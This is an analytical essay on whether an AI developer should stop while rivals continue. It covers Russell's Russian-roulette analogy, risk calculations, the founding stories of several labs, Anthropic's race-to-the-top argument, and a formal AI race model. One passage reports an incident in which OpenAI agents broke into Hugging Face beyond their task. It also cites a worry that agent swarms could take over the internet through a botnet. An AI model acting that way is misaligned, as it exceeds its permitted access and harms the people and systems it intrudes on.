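# The many-revolvers objection: should an AI developer stop while its rivals continue?

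## The Russian roulette analogy and what it leaves out

In Russian roulette a player loads one cartridge into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. With six chambers the chance of dying is one in six, or about 16.7%. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Critics compare these companies to players of the game because they are building systems that, by their own leaders' estimates, might kill everyone.

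The many-revolvers objection is a reply to the Russian roulette analogy. A roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, but a developer who stops while its rivals continue is still in danger, as is everyone else, because the rivals hold revolvers too. Executives who argue this way tend to speak of an arms race instead. Some people conclude that a careful company should keep building. Whether that follows depends on what the objection claims and on how one thinks an AI catastrophe would happen.

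### Russell's charge and his concession

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, has made the roulette comparison repeatedly. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a December interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he described AI companies as coming into people's houses, putting a gun to their children's heads and pulling the trigger. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that it was a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". NDTV published the interview as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026).

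Russell has also said that, by the developers' own estimates, the odds are worse than in real Russian roulette. This is true of some estimates. On the podcast, he said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the risk at up to 25% and Elon Musk at 30%, both above one in six. But Sundar Pichai of Google has said 10%, according to Whitworth's (2025) interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Whitworth also describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. These numbers are guesses and shouldn't be given much weight. Russell said in legal testimony that he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from.

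Although he accuses the main companies' chief executives, he said in New Delhi that he believed each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do it unilaterally, because investors would fire them. Some had said so in public, he added, and some had told him privately. One, whom he would not name, told him that no single company could pull out and only governments could end the race. That executive did not expect governments to act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best available hope. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, voiced very similar concerns to him about a race that the companies could not leave, according to the testimony in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

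These executives say they cannot manage *unilateral restraint*, which means stopping or slowing without any agreement that rivals will do the same. This differs from everyone stopping at once. When the podcast's host offered Russell an imaginary button that would halt all progress in AI, Russell said he would not press it yet, since he still saw a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. No company has such a button, because each can stop only its own work.

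Russell's concession contains two separate obstacles. The first is that a company's investors put their money in to get artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board), so they would dismiss a chief executive who called a halt, and a successor would presumably restart the work. In that case the company never really stops. The second is that even if the company does stop, rivals fill the gap. Both obstacles appear in the New Delhi remarks, as reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).

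The many-revolvers objection depends only on the competitors. Impatient investors make stopping difficult, perhaps impossible for one person, but this has no bearing on how much good a stop would do if a company managed one.

### The objection, step by step

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A lone player of Russian roulette who puts the revolver down is safe.
2. A developer who stops building dangerous AI is not safe, and neither is anyone else, if other developers continue.
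3. The roulette player ought to put the gun down because doing so ends the danger.
4. So the duty to put the gun down does not carry over to a developer whose rivals continue.

Anyone who grants that the technology is dangerous should accept steps 1 and 2, but step 3 is doubtful. One reason to put down a gun is to end the danger. Another is that pulling the trigger adds to the danger, and that reason can still apply however many other guns there are.

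Another problem with Step 1 is that it concerns the player's own safety, whereas Russell's complaint is about the people the players are aiming at. If four men are pointing revolvers at a stranger and one lowers his, the stranger may still die, but hardly anyone would say that lowering the gun was pointless.

The objection has two forms. The *weak form* is that stopping alone does not remove the risk, and the *strong form* is that stopping alone does no good or does harm. The weak form is close to a truism, but step 4 does not follow from it, because reducing the risk is still worthwhile. Only the strong form could excuse a developer from stopping on the grounds of what stopping would achieve.

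People easily move between the two forms of the objection. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels's July 2026 article in Noema Magazine, Russell speaks for a chief executive who refuses to release another system until someone has solved the problem of controlling it. The company goes out of business, the investors fire the executive, "and no good would come of it". Those last words are the strong form, or very near it, but the rest lists costs to the company and its boss. Russell takes the predicament as a reason for governments to broker an agreement or impose control, not as a reason for the executive to race on. He reads the statements by Amodei and Hassabis that they would stop if everyone else did as a signal to governments to do this.

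Russell calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and so does Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026 after the heads of several rival companies had called for a slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but if both press on, they end up worse off than if both had held back. Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both also faced pressure from the stock market not to slow down, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale.

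This explains well why nobody stops, but it doesn't support the strong form. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who holds back alone does worse and the other player does better. Holding back therefore hurts the player who does it, but that doesn't make it useless. The game's payoffs also leave out what happens to the public, which is not one of the two players.

### Two pictures of the danger

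Whether the strong form is true depends on how the harm would come about, as two simple calculations show. Their percentages are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose four developers each build a system, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none causes one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%, slightly worse than Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 14.3%.

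The total risk falls by 4.3 points rather than the full 5 because in some of the cases where the fourth system would have gone wrong, another would have gone wrong anyway. The benefit of one developer leaving shrinks as the number of developers grows, but it never reaches zero. With twenty developers at 5% each, the total risk is about 64%, and one departure lowers it by just under two points. If the risks are separate, the weak form of the objection is true and the strong form is false.

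Now suppose the first developer to build a system gets so far ahead that later systems make no difference. Two developers are equally likely to be first. The careful one's system carries a 5% risk and the careless one's carries 12%, so the risk to everyone is the average, 8.5%. If the careful developer stops, the careless one is sure to be first and the risk rises to 12%. Here the strong form is true in its harsher version, since a well-meant withdrawal has added 3.5 percentage points of risk.

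So the weak and strong forms go with different views of where the danger lies, and two people can argue for a long time about the ethics of stopping when what they really disagree about is this. Both sums also hold everyone else's risk fixed when one developer leaves, although a developer's presence may change how much care its rivals take. Even without that complication, modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the answers:

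| Changed assumption | Risk if all continue | Risk if one stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate risks; a newcomer at 5% takes the vacant place | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Separate risks; a newcomer at 12% takes the vacant place | 18.5% | 24.6% |
| Four developers at 5%, but all four systems share one flaw and fail together | 5% | 5% |
| Only the first system matters; the developer that stops is the 12% one | 8.5% | 5% |

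The newcomers in the table introduce *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. If another company takes over the departing developer's staff and customers and builds what that developer would have built, stopping gains nothing, and if the newcomer is less careful, stopping does harm. This applies only if the newcomer would otherwise have built less or nothing. Rivals that would have continued anyway are already in the sum, so treating them as replacements counts them twice.

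The shared-flaw row matters because the developers may well be making the same mistakes. If all four systems would fail for the same reason, removing one does not reduce the danger.

Russell has given some support to the idea that the first system is decisive. He testified on 4 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as the only expert witness Musk's side called to address AI technology directly, according to eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he described a "winner take all" struggle and told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead.

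This argument is incomplete, because a big advantage over competitors does not make their systems harmless. Later systems would stop mattering only if the winner could prevent or contain the dangerous ones and chose to do so. Otherwise, competitors would still add to the risk.

The accidents so far look more like separate risks. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while working on a task that did not call for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A second-placed or third-placed developer's system could also cause the smaller catastrophes that Russell sketched for Whitworth,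 such as a coordinated attack on financial markets or an engineered pandemic. But similar incidents at several companies also fit the shared-flaw row.

Both pictures could be right about different dangers. Each developer could add its own risk of accidents along the way, while the danger at the end could depend on who builds the decisive first system. A careful developer that stopped would then lower the first risk and raise the second, and it is far from obvious which change would be larger.

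### The people who never agreed to play

This arithmetic does not address Russell's other objection, that the companies are acting "without our permission". "Did they ask us? No," he said on the podcast. Unlike someone who plays roulette with their own life, the people at risk from AI have not chosen to take that risk. Each developer still lacks their consent, even if its rivals are endangering them too.

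A defender of the careful developer might answer that the public, if asked, would prefer an 8.5% risk to a 12% risk and would tell the developer to keep going. On the first-system picture, perhaps it would. But that is a reason to ask the public, and a company that guesses the public's answer has an interest in guessing yes.

The public might also reject both numbers. In testimony taken in December 2025 for the Musk case, PC Gamer reports, Russell put the extinction risk that people would accept as reasonable at closer to one in 100 million per year. He gave Whitworth a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion, and said that present AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples match a 10% risk spread over a century, or one in a thousand per year. By that standard, every risk figure in the sums above is far too high, whoever stops. Where the strong form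 of the objection holds, it shows that one intolerable option is better than another. It gives no one permission to impose either, which is why Russell addresses his complaint to governments as well as to companies. Amodei grants part of the point in his essay, where he says that society must have a say in how the technology is used.

### The careful-player argument

Some developers extend the many-revolvers objection into the *careful-player argument*, which is that if someone will build dangerous AI anyway, it is better for a more careful developer to be among the builders, or ahead of them. Even in its strong form, the objection is only about whether to leave, while the careful-player argument is also a reason to join and to try to win.

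Amodei makes a version of this objection in his essay. He writes that refusing to build "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building too fast is reckless. Anthropic has therefore looked for a middle way, building carefully and succeeding commercially in the hope that AI companies will compete on safety. The rival he describes there is an authoritarian state, which is a somewhat different worry from a careless company, and a developer could be right about one and wrong about the other.

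The claim that someone else will build the technology anyway leaves out when they will build it. Martin describes a collective fatalism in the industry, the belief that if it is possible to invent the technology, sooner or later some human being will. Even if that is correct, one developer's departure could affect how soon models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two before then, spent on alignment (getting systems to do what their makers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. If the departure caused any delay, it would have done some good that neither sum includes. The careful-player argument therefore requires a rival who would get there at nearly the same time and with less care.

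Anthropic's plan follows the objection fairly closely. The company committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access much like an employee's, but left limits on the rate of progress to agreement among companies and then among governments. Inspectors do not slow anything down by themselves, so admitting them is not unilateral restraint in the sense used here. It does bear on the least certain number in the second sum, the one that marks a developer as careful. At present each company mostly supplies that number for itself, and few are likely to pick the 12%, which is why critics think every developer can use the argument to justify continuing.

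## Laboratories founded to be safer than the last

People have used the careful-player argument to start AI companies as well as to keep them going. Since 2015, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have all presented their new laboratory as safer than existing ones, and all but Safe Superintelligence's founders said which existing laboratory they distrusted. None of the older laboratories closed as a result, so each founding added a competitor.

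### OpenAI, so that Google would not be first

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Musk later quoted Altman's email in a complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon reprinted. The full exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

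Altman had no AI laboratory at this point. He treated the premise that nobody could stop AI as a reason to start one, which is a bigger step than declining to leave the field. The two men were also planning an open letter calling for regulation, but in June Altman suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

Musk gave a more personal account at the trial in April 2026. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life-forms, and that OpenAI existed because of that remark. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Altman had wanted to keep AI away "from the bad guys".

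The founders planned some safeguards. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. The announcement they drafted in December described a nonprofit with no duty to make money. They also presented OpenAI as open, but that commitment was weaker than it looked. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, answered that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime but that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

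Competition with Google was the reason for founding OpenAI and later for changing it. In February 2016 Musk urged OpenAI to offer higher pay, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind", Google's laboratory. By 2017, according to a post by OpenAI that draws on Musk's court filing, the founders feared that AGI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise from donations. Musk argued for joining OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which he conceded that even then the chance of counterbalancing Google was small, though not zero.

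Musk resigned as co-chair in 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit, whose investors could earn only limited returns. In April 2025 OpenAI was turning this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, while insisting that the nonprofit would remain. Twelve former employees had just asked the court in Musk's case to consider their allegations about Altman. OpenAI replied that Anthropic, where some of them now worked, had the same structure (Fortune, 2025).

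These accounts come from people suing one another, and each side has publicised the emails that suit it. They disagree about who betrayed whom, but Musk and his opponents both cite Google as the reason OpenAI needed money. Altman also got roughly what he asked for in 2015. By the time of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI was calling itself the leading AI research laboratory, which would mean that someone other than Google had got ahead. But the case for preferring OpenAI had rested partly on its being a nonprofit that shared its work, and much of that had changed by then.

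### Anthropic's version, step by step

In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. He has blamed distrust and dishonesty for his departure, according to a summary of his June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That explains why he left, but not why he founded a competing laboratory. Anthropic's reasons for building one depend on one another, and each needs separate support.

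In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company acknowledges that it is developing a technology it thinks might be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". The bet assumes that powerful AI "is coming regardless" of what Anthropic does. In that case, the company argues, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

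In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic noted that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which left a lot of room for growth. This is a good reason to expect fast progress, but it gives little reason to think that progress would have been just as fast without the people making the forecast.

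The next link is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic gave several grounds for this in 2023:

- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

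An Anthropic researcher's later post, *The Checklist*, treats keeping up with the frontier as a safety task because much of the company's safety work requires frontier technology.

This seems right about the research but less convincing about the need for a new company. Anthropic now admits embedded evaluators, so a person can study a frontier model without owning the laboratory that trained it. The reply is that a laboratory has to grant that access, and in 2021 there was little reason to expect that OpenAI or Google would. Anthropic also wants to put safety research into real systems quickly, which an outside researcher can't do.

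Commercial success pays for frontier research, and Anthropic says it also gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The claim about influence is plausible, since governments do listen to large AI companies, but it is also the easiest part of the argument to abuse. Once revenue counts as a means to safety, nearly any profitable decision can be justified on safety grounds.

### The race to the top

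The last step in the argument is that rivals will copy good practice. Amodei calls this the *race to the top*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he says he means showing that responsible practices are workable and then using market-like forces to spread them, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

His example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some practice, X. When one of them accepts an offer, he tells the recruit, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

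From this Amodei concludes that a company run in this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is a much stronger claim than that the company would be safer than OpenAI. Even the most careful company in the industry could fail to lower the overall risk, because its presence might also make everyone go faster. Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

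The blogger thezvi commented on that footnote. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and rivals follow it in both races. If being second is enough for the race to the top, there is less reason to be first. He also thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", so he would see little value in reaching it.

Amodei also rejects the Russian roulette analogy. He writes that the risk of building AI depends on what developers do, and isn't a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice, as some people imagine. He is right, but it doesn't follow that one company can reduce the risk from every developer's AI. The race to the top is his explanation of how one might.

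In the same essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason is a form of the many-revolvers objection. The other two would still apply if every rival closed, which is why thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The blogger Scott Alexander had already raised that question.

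### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in the most advanced AI development. In April he announced a competitor to the existing chatbots, and in July he launched his next laboratory, xAI, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*. OpenAI's timeline has him starting xAI in March, the month of the letter, though OpenAI was his opponent in court when it published this. One could see this as an example of the many-revolvers objection, since he asked everyone to stop and started building his own AI when they did not. If OpenAI's date is right, he gave other developers little time to respond.

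He also claimed that his system would be safer by design. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humans are an interesting part of it, and he compared this to people's respect for chimpanzees. He hoped it would do "more good than bad" as a third option beside Google and OpenAI, which had become closed and dependent on Microsoft, The Decoder (2023) reported. TechCentral describes the plan as a "maximally curious" AI rather than one with an explicitly programmed morality.

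The chimpanzee comparison weakens his argument, since chimpanzees are endangered, mainly because of humans. xAI also doesn't have much of a reputation for care among people who follow AI development. When thezvi considered how a company might game compulsory risk reports, he named xAI and Meta, although he added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do it too.

In June 2024, Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Hetzner, 2024), seven months after taking part in a failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. In its founding statement, the company named no rival and promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. It said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

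This was a sensible response to what had happened at OpenAI, where the need for money had reshaped the organisation. The founders have kept their word on products. By July 2026 the company had released nothing and given no public demonstration in two years, yet investors valued it at about $32 billion. That month the chip maker Nvidia invested and agreed to supply computing power that should increase the company's training capacity tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the money raised at $7 billion in August and suggested a product might be close.

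The founders don't need customers, but they still need large investors to fund computing at this scale. Their secrecy also means the company takes almost no part in the race to the top, because rivals can't copy safety work they can't see, even if it is excellent. Nvidia had "rare access" to the research before it invested, but hardly anyone else has seen any.

### The licence reply

The *licence reply* is the criticism that the careful-player argument restrains almost nobody, because every developer that thinks itself safer than some rival can use it.

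Suppose there are five developers, A to E, ranked from most to least careful. Suppose also that only the first system matters, that each developer is equally likely to build it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if A builds it, 6% for B, 8% for C, 10% for D and 12% for E. With all five racing, the overall risk is the average, 8%. These numbers are again invented for easy arithmetic.

| Developer | Risk if it is first | Can it truthfully say that a less careful developer is still playing? | Overall risk if it alone stops |
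| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | Yes | 9% |
| B | 6% | Yes | 8.5% |
| C | 8% | Yes | 8% |
| D | 10% | Yes | 7.5% |
| E | 12% | No | 7% |

Four of the five can truthfully say that someone less careful is still playing, but only A and B would raise the risk by leaving. C's departure would change nothing, and D's would make everyone safer, even though D's excuse for staying is true.

The excuse compares a developer with its worst rival, but the relevant comparison is with whoever would win if it left. That test is much harder to pass, and few people who use the careful-player argument state it. The example also favors the argument by assuming that only the first system matters. If each system carried a separate risk, the total would be about 34%, and any developer's departure would lower it. Even A's departure would lower it to about 31.5%.

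E has no excuse on these figures, but it could probably find one, perhaps by pointing to a sixth company that would take its place or to a foreign government. If E did stop, D would become the least careful developer and lose its excuse, then C would, and so on until A was alone with nobody to point to. If every developer applied the excuse honestly, it would eventually run out for all of them. But the least careful developer has to stop first, and it has to know that it is the least careful.

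The least careful developer probably wouldn't know that it was the least careful. Suppose that each developer underestimates its own risk by three percentage points and judges the other four correctly. E, whose true risk is 12%, now puts itself at 9%, sees D at 10%, and concludes that a less careful developer is still playing. All five developers then have that excuse. The harder test, whether the risk would rise if a developer left, also fails. C and D now wrongly believe that it would, so four of the five pass when only two should.

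A three-point error is small in this field, where the leaders' own published estimates of the danger run from 10% to 30%. There are also reasons to expect companies to overestimate their own safety. Staff see their own company's safety work in detail, but they see a rival mainly through its accidents and the people who leave it. Staff who lose faith in a company's care tend to leave, as Anthropic's founders did, so those who remain tend to trust it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its work on AI development might bias its view of how fast AI would progress, and its view of its own care could be biased too. None of the four founding groups concluded that the laboratory they were leaving or opposing was the safer one. Founders would be unlikely to conclude that, which is the problem with relying on laboratories to rank their own safety.

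An OpenAI employee known as roon has noticed the pattern too. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes his remark that whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster", where "it" is the arrival of powerful AI.

### What rivals copied

Anthropic replies that its presence changes how the others behave. The table leaves this out because it holds every risk fixed. If A's example lowered the risk from each of the other four by two points, the overall risk would fall from 8% to 6.4%, and the benefit of having A in the game would be larger than the table shows. So it matters a good deal whether rivals have copied anything from Anthropic.

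There is some evidence that laboratories founded to be safer have led their rivals to adopt similar safety policies. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards and included a promise to pause that the company has since withdrawn. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks, and Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that these share structural features with Anthropic's. But he adds that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents on their own, so the race-to-the-top claim is "harder to falsify than it looks".

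Embedded evaluators are a clearer example because the order of events is known. Anthropic committed itself to admitting them in September 2026, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Here too, both commitments have gaps. According to thezvi, the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying.

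Amodei's recruitment story is first-hand evidence, and he is better placed than most people to know what rivals became interested in. But he does not say which practices X stood for, or what the rivals did once they were interested. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic also have a reason to praise its safety practices, whether or not those practices drew them there, and thezvi worries that this gives other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about safety. This may not matter much for the race to the top, since a rival that overestimates their interest will still do more to make its work safe.

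Dubach thinks that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. But competition could also increase that incentive, because a company losing good researchers to Anthropic has more reason to match what attracts them, at least when doing so costs little. Publishing a framework costs little, but holding back a profitable model for months is expensive, and recruits' preferences would have to be very strong to make it worthwhile.

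Rivals can also copy a safety-minded company's choices when those choices suit them. When OpenAI defended its move away from the capped-profit structure, it cited Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, as a precedent. Anthropic's example helped a rival justify a structure with fewer limits on profit.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

The strongest evidence against the careful-player argument is the work Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. By Anthropic's own account, several of them worked out *scaling laws* in 2019, which showed that AI systems improve predictably with more computation and data. Partly because of those results, the same team led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

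Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible and to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, while colleagues favoured more gradual steps. He planned to build the model quickly, get ahead, and delay its release. OpenAI instead opened it to outside developers in June 2020. Hao writes that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but that Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool efforts on one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT's release.

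If that's right, powerful language models were not coming regardless in 2020, or not as fast. Google had the talent, the money and the basic invention, but its leaders did not make the large bet until OpenAI showed that it worked. Somebody would probably have made it eventually, but by Amodei's own reasoning about the value of extra time, even a year or two of delay would have been worth having.

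The episode was also an early test of the careful-player argument, and it went badly. Careful people built the most capable model of its day so that they could control its release, but they did not end up controlling it. Anthropic's founders might say that this is why they needed their own company, since they could hold a model back at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and became the best-known AI product in the world. Nobody can know whether Claude would have taken that place, but Anthropic gave up the chance when no rival had yet done the same. The company also says it generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field.

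The restraint was limited, however. Anthropic held back the release but kept building, and it began deploying Claude in 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The aim was to avoid pushing the public frontier forward, and the restraint lasted while Anthropic was ahead of what the public could use. By November 2026 Amodei was writing about having given up substantial parts of the company's commercial lead, which implies that Anthropic had taken one.

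### What a real difference would look like

Defenders of the careful-player argument can fairly answer the licence reply by saying that the argument doesn't become false when a careful company uses it just because careless ones can use it too. Some drivers are safer than others, even though a drunk driver can also say that other people drive worse. The argument also commits a company that uses it to being more careful than its rivals, and the company loses its justification if it behaves as they do. On this view, the licence reply gives outsiders a reason to check a company's claim to be more careful, and gives companies a reason to make that claim checkable.

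Useful evidence of a difference would be conduct that costs money or delays work, that a less careful company would not have chosen anyway, and that outsiders can verify. Testing a model before release shows very little, because all the major developers do that. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 shows more, and so do some of the steps it took on its own in November 2026. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it put off the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than a pause after an accident, because even a careless company might pause then.

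Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can start work on its own successor without human involvement. The two rules do not cover quite the same thing, but the gap between them roughly measures how much the presence of rivals matters to him. He accepts two weeks when Anthropic acts alone and asks for two or three months if everyone must wait. This is consistent with the many-revolvers objection, but it also means that by his standards Anthropic is less careful than it ought to be, and a rival that looks only at its conduct will see a two-week wait.

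Stopping would be the clearest way for such a laboratory to differ from its rivals. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The company had already said in 2023 that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, its role might be to sound the alarm and channel effort into halting AI progress. But it also warned that the worst cases could look like the good ones until very powerful systems existed, and thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how he would learn in time that he was wrong. The decision rests with people whose company, careers and fortunes depend on continuing. The promise would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance which findings would make it stop, and let the embedded evaluators judge whether it had reached them.

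## What one more careful developer does to a race

The earlier calculations assumed that each developer's risk stays the same whoever else is in the race. On that assumption, and if only the first system matters, a careful developer (5% risk) that joins a careless one (12%) with an even chance of being first lowers the total risk from 12% to 8.5%. But the careless developer may cut its testing to stay ahead of the new rival. If that raises its own risk to 19%, the total risk is back at 12%, and if its risk rises further, the careful developer's entry has increased the total.

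The room for error depends on how strong and how careful the newcomer is:

| Newcomer's chance of being first | Newcomer's own risk | Entry does harm once the careless developer's risk passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 25% | 5% | 14.3% |

If a newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning, even a little extra haste by the careless developer could cancel the benefit of its joining. The newcomer replaces the careless developer's system with a safer one only a quarter of the time, but its presence may make the careless developer hurry in every case. This problem is partly offset because a weak newcomer would probably cause less haste. The 8% row is included because the newcomer is racing too and may become less careful after it joins.

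It is hard to measure how much a newcomer makes rivals hurry, because nobody can rerun the same race without it. Researchers have mostly studied the question with models.

### Skill, safety and enmity

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on whether countries might agree to a moratorium, traces the first formal model of this kind to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first AI, and the model has four quantities:

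- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance puts it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, which it chooses, from 1 (every precaution) down to 0 (none).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds another team succeeding.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s. The team with the highest score builds first, and only its system affects the outcome. That system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.6. The winner's system then has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 10% if the more capable team had won.

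A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At zero enmity (e = 0), a team doesn't care who wins as long as the system is safe.

In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss,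 at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Crowded races are dangerous because each team has a small chance of winning. A team with four rivals expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it bears little of the harm from its own recklessness.

If µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
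| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. So does more knowledge, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it must limit its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

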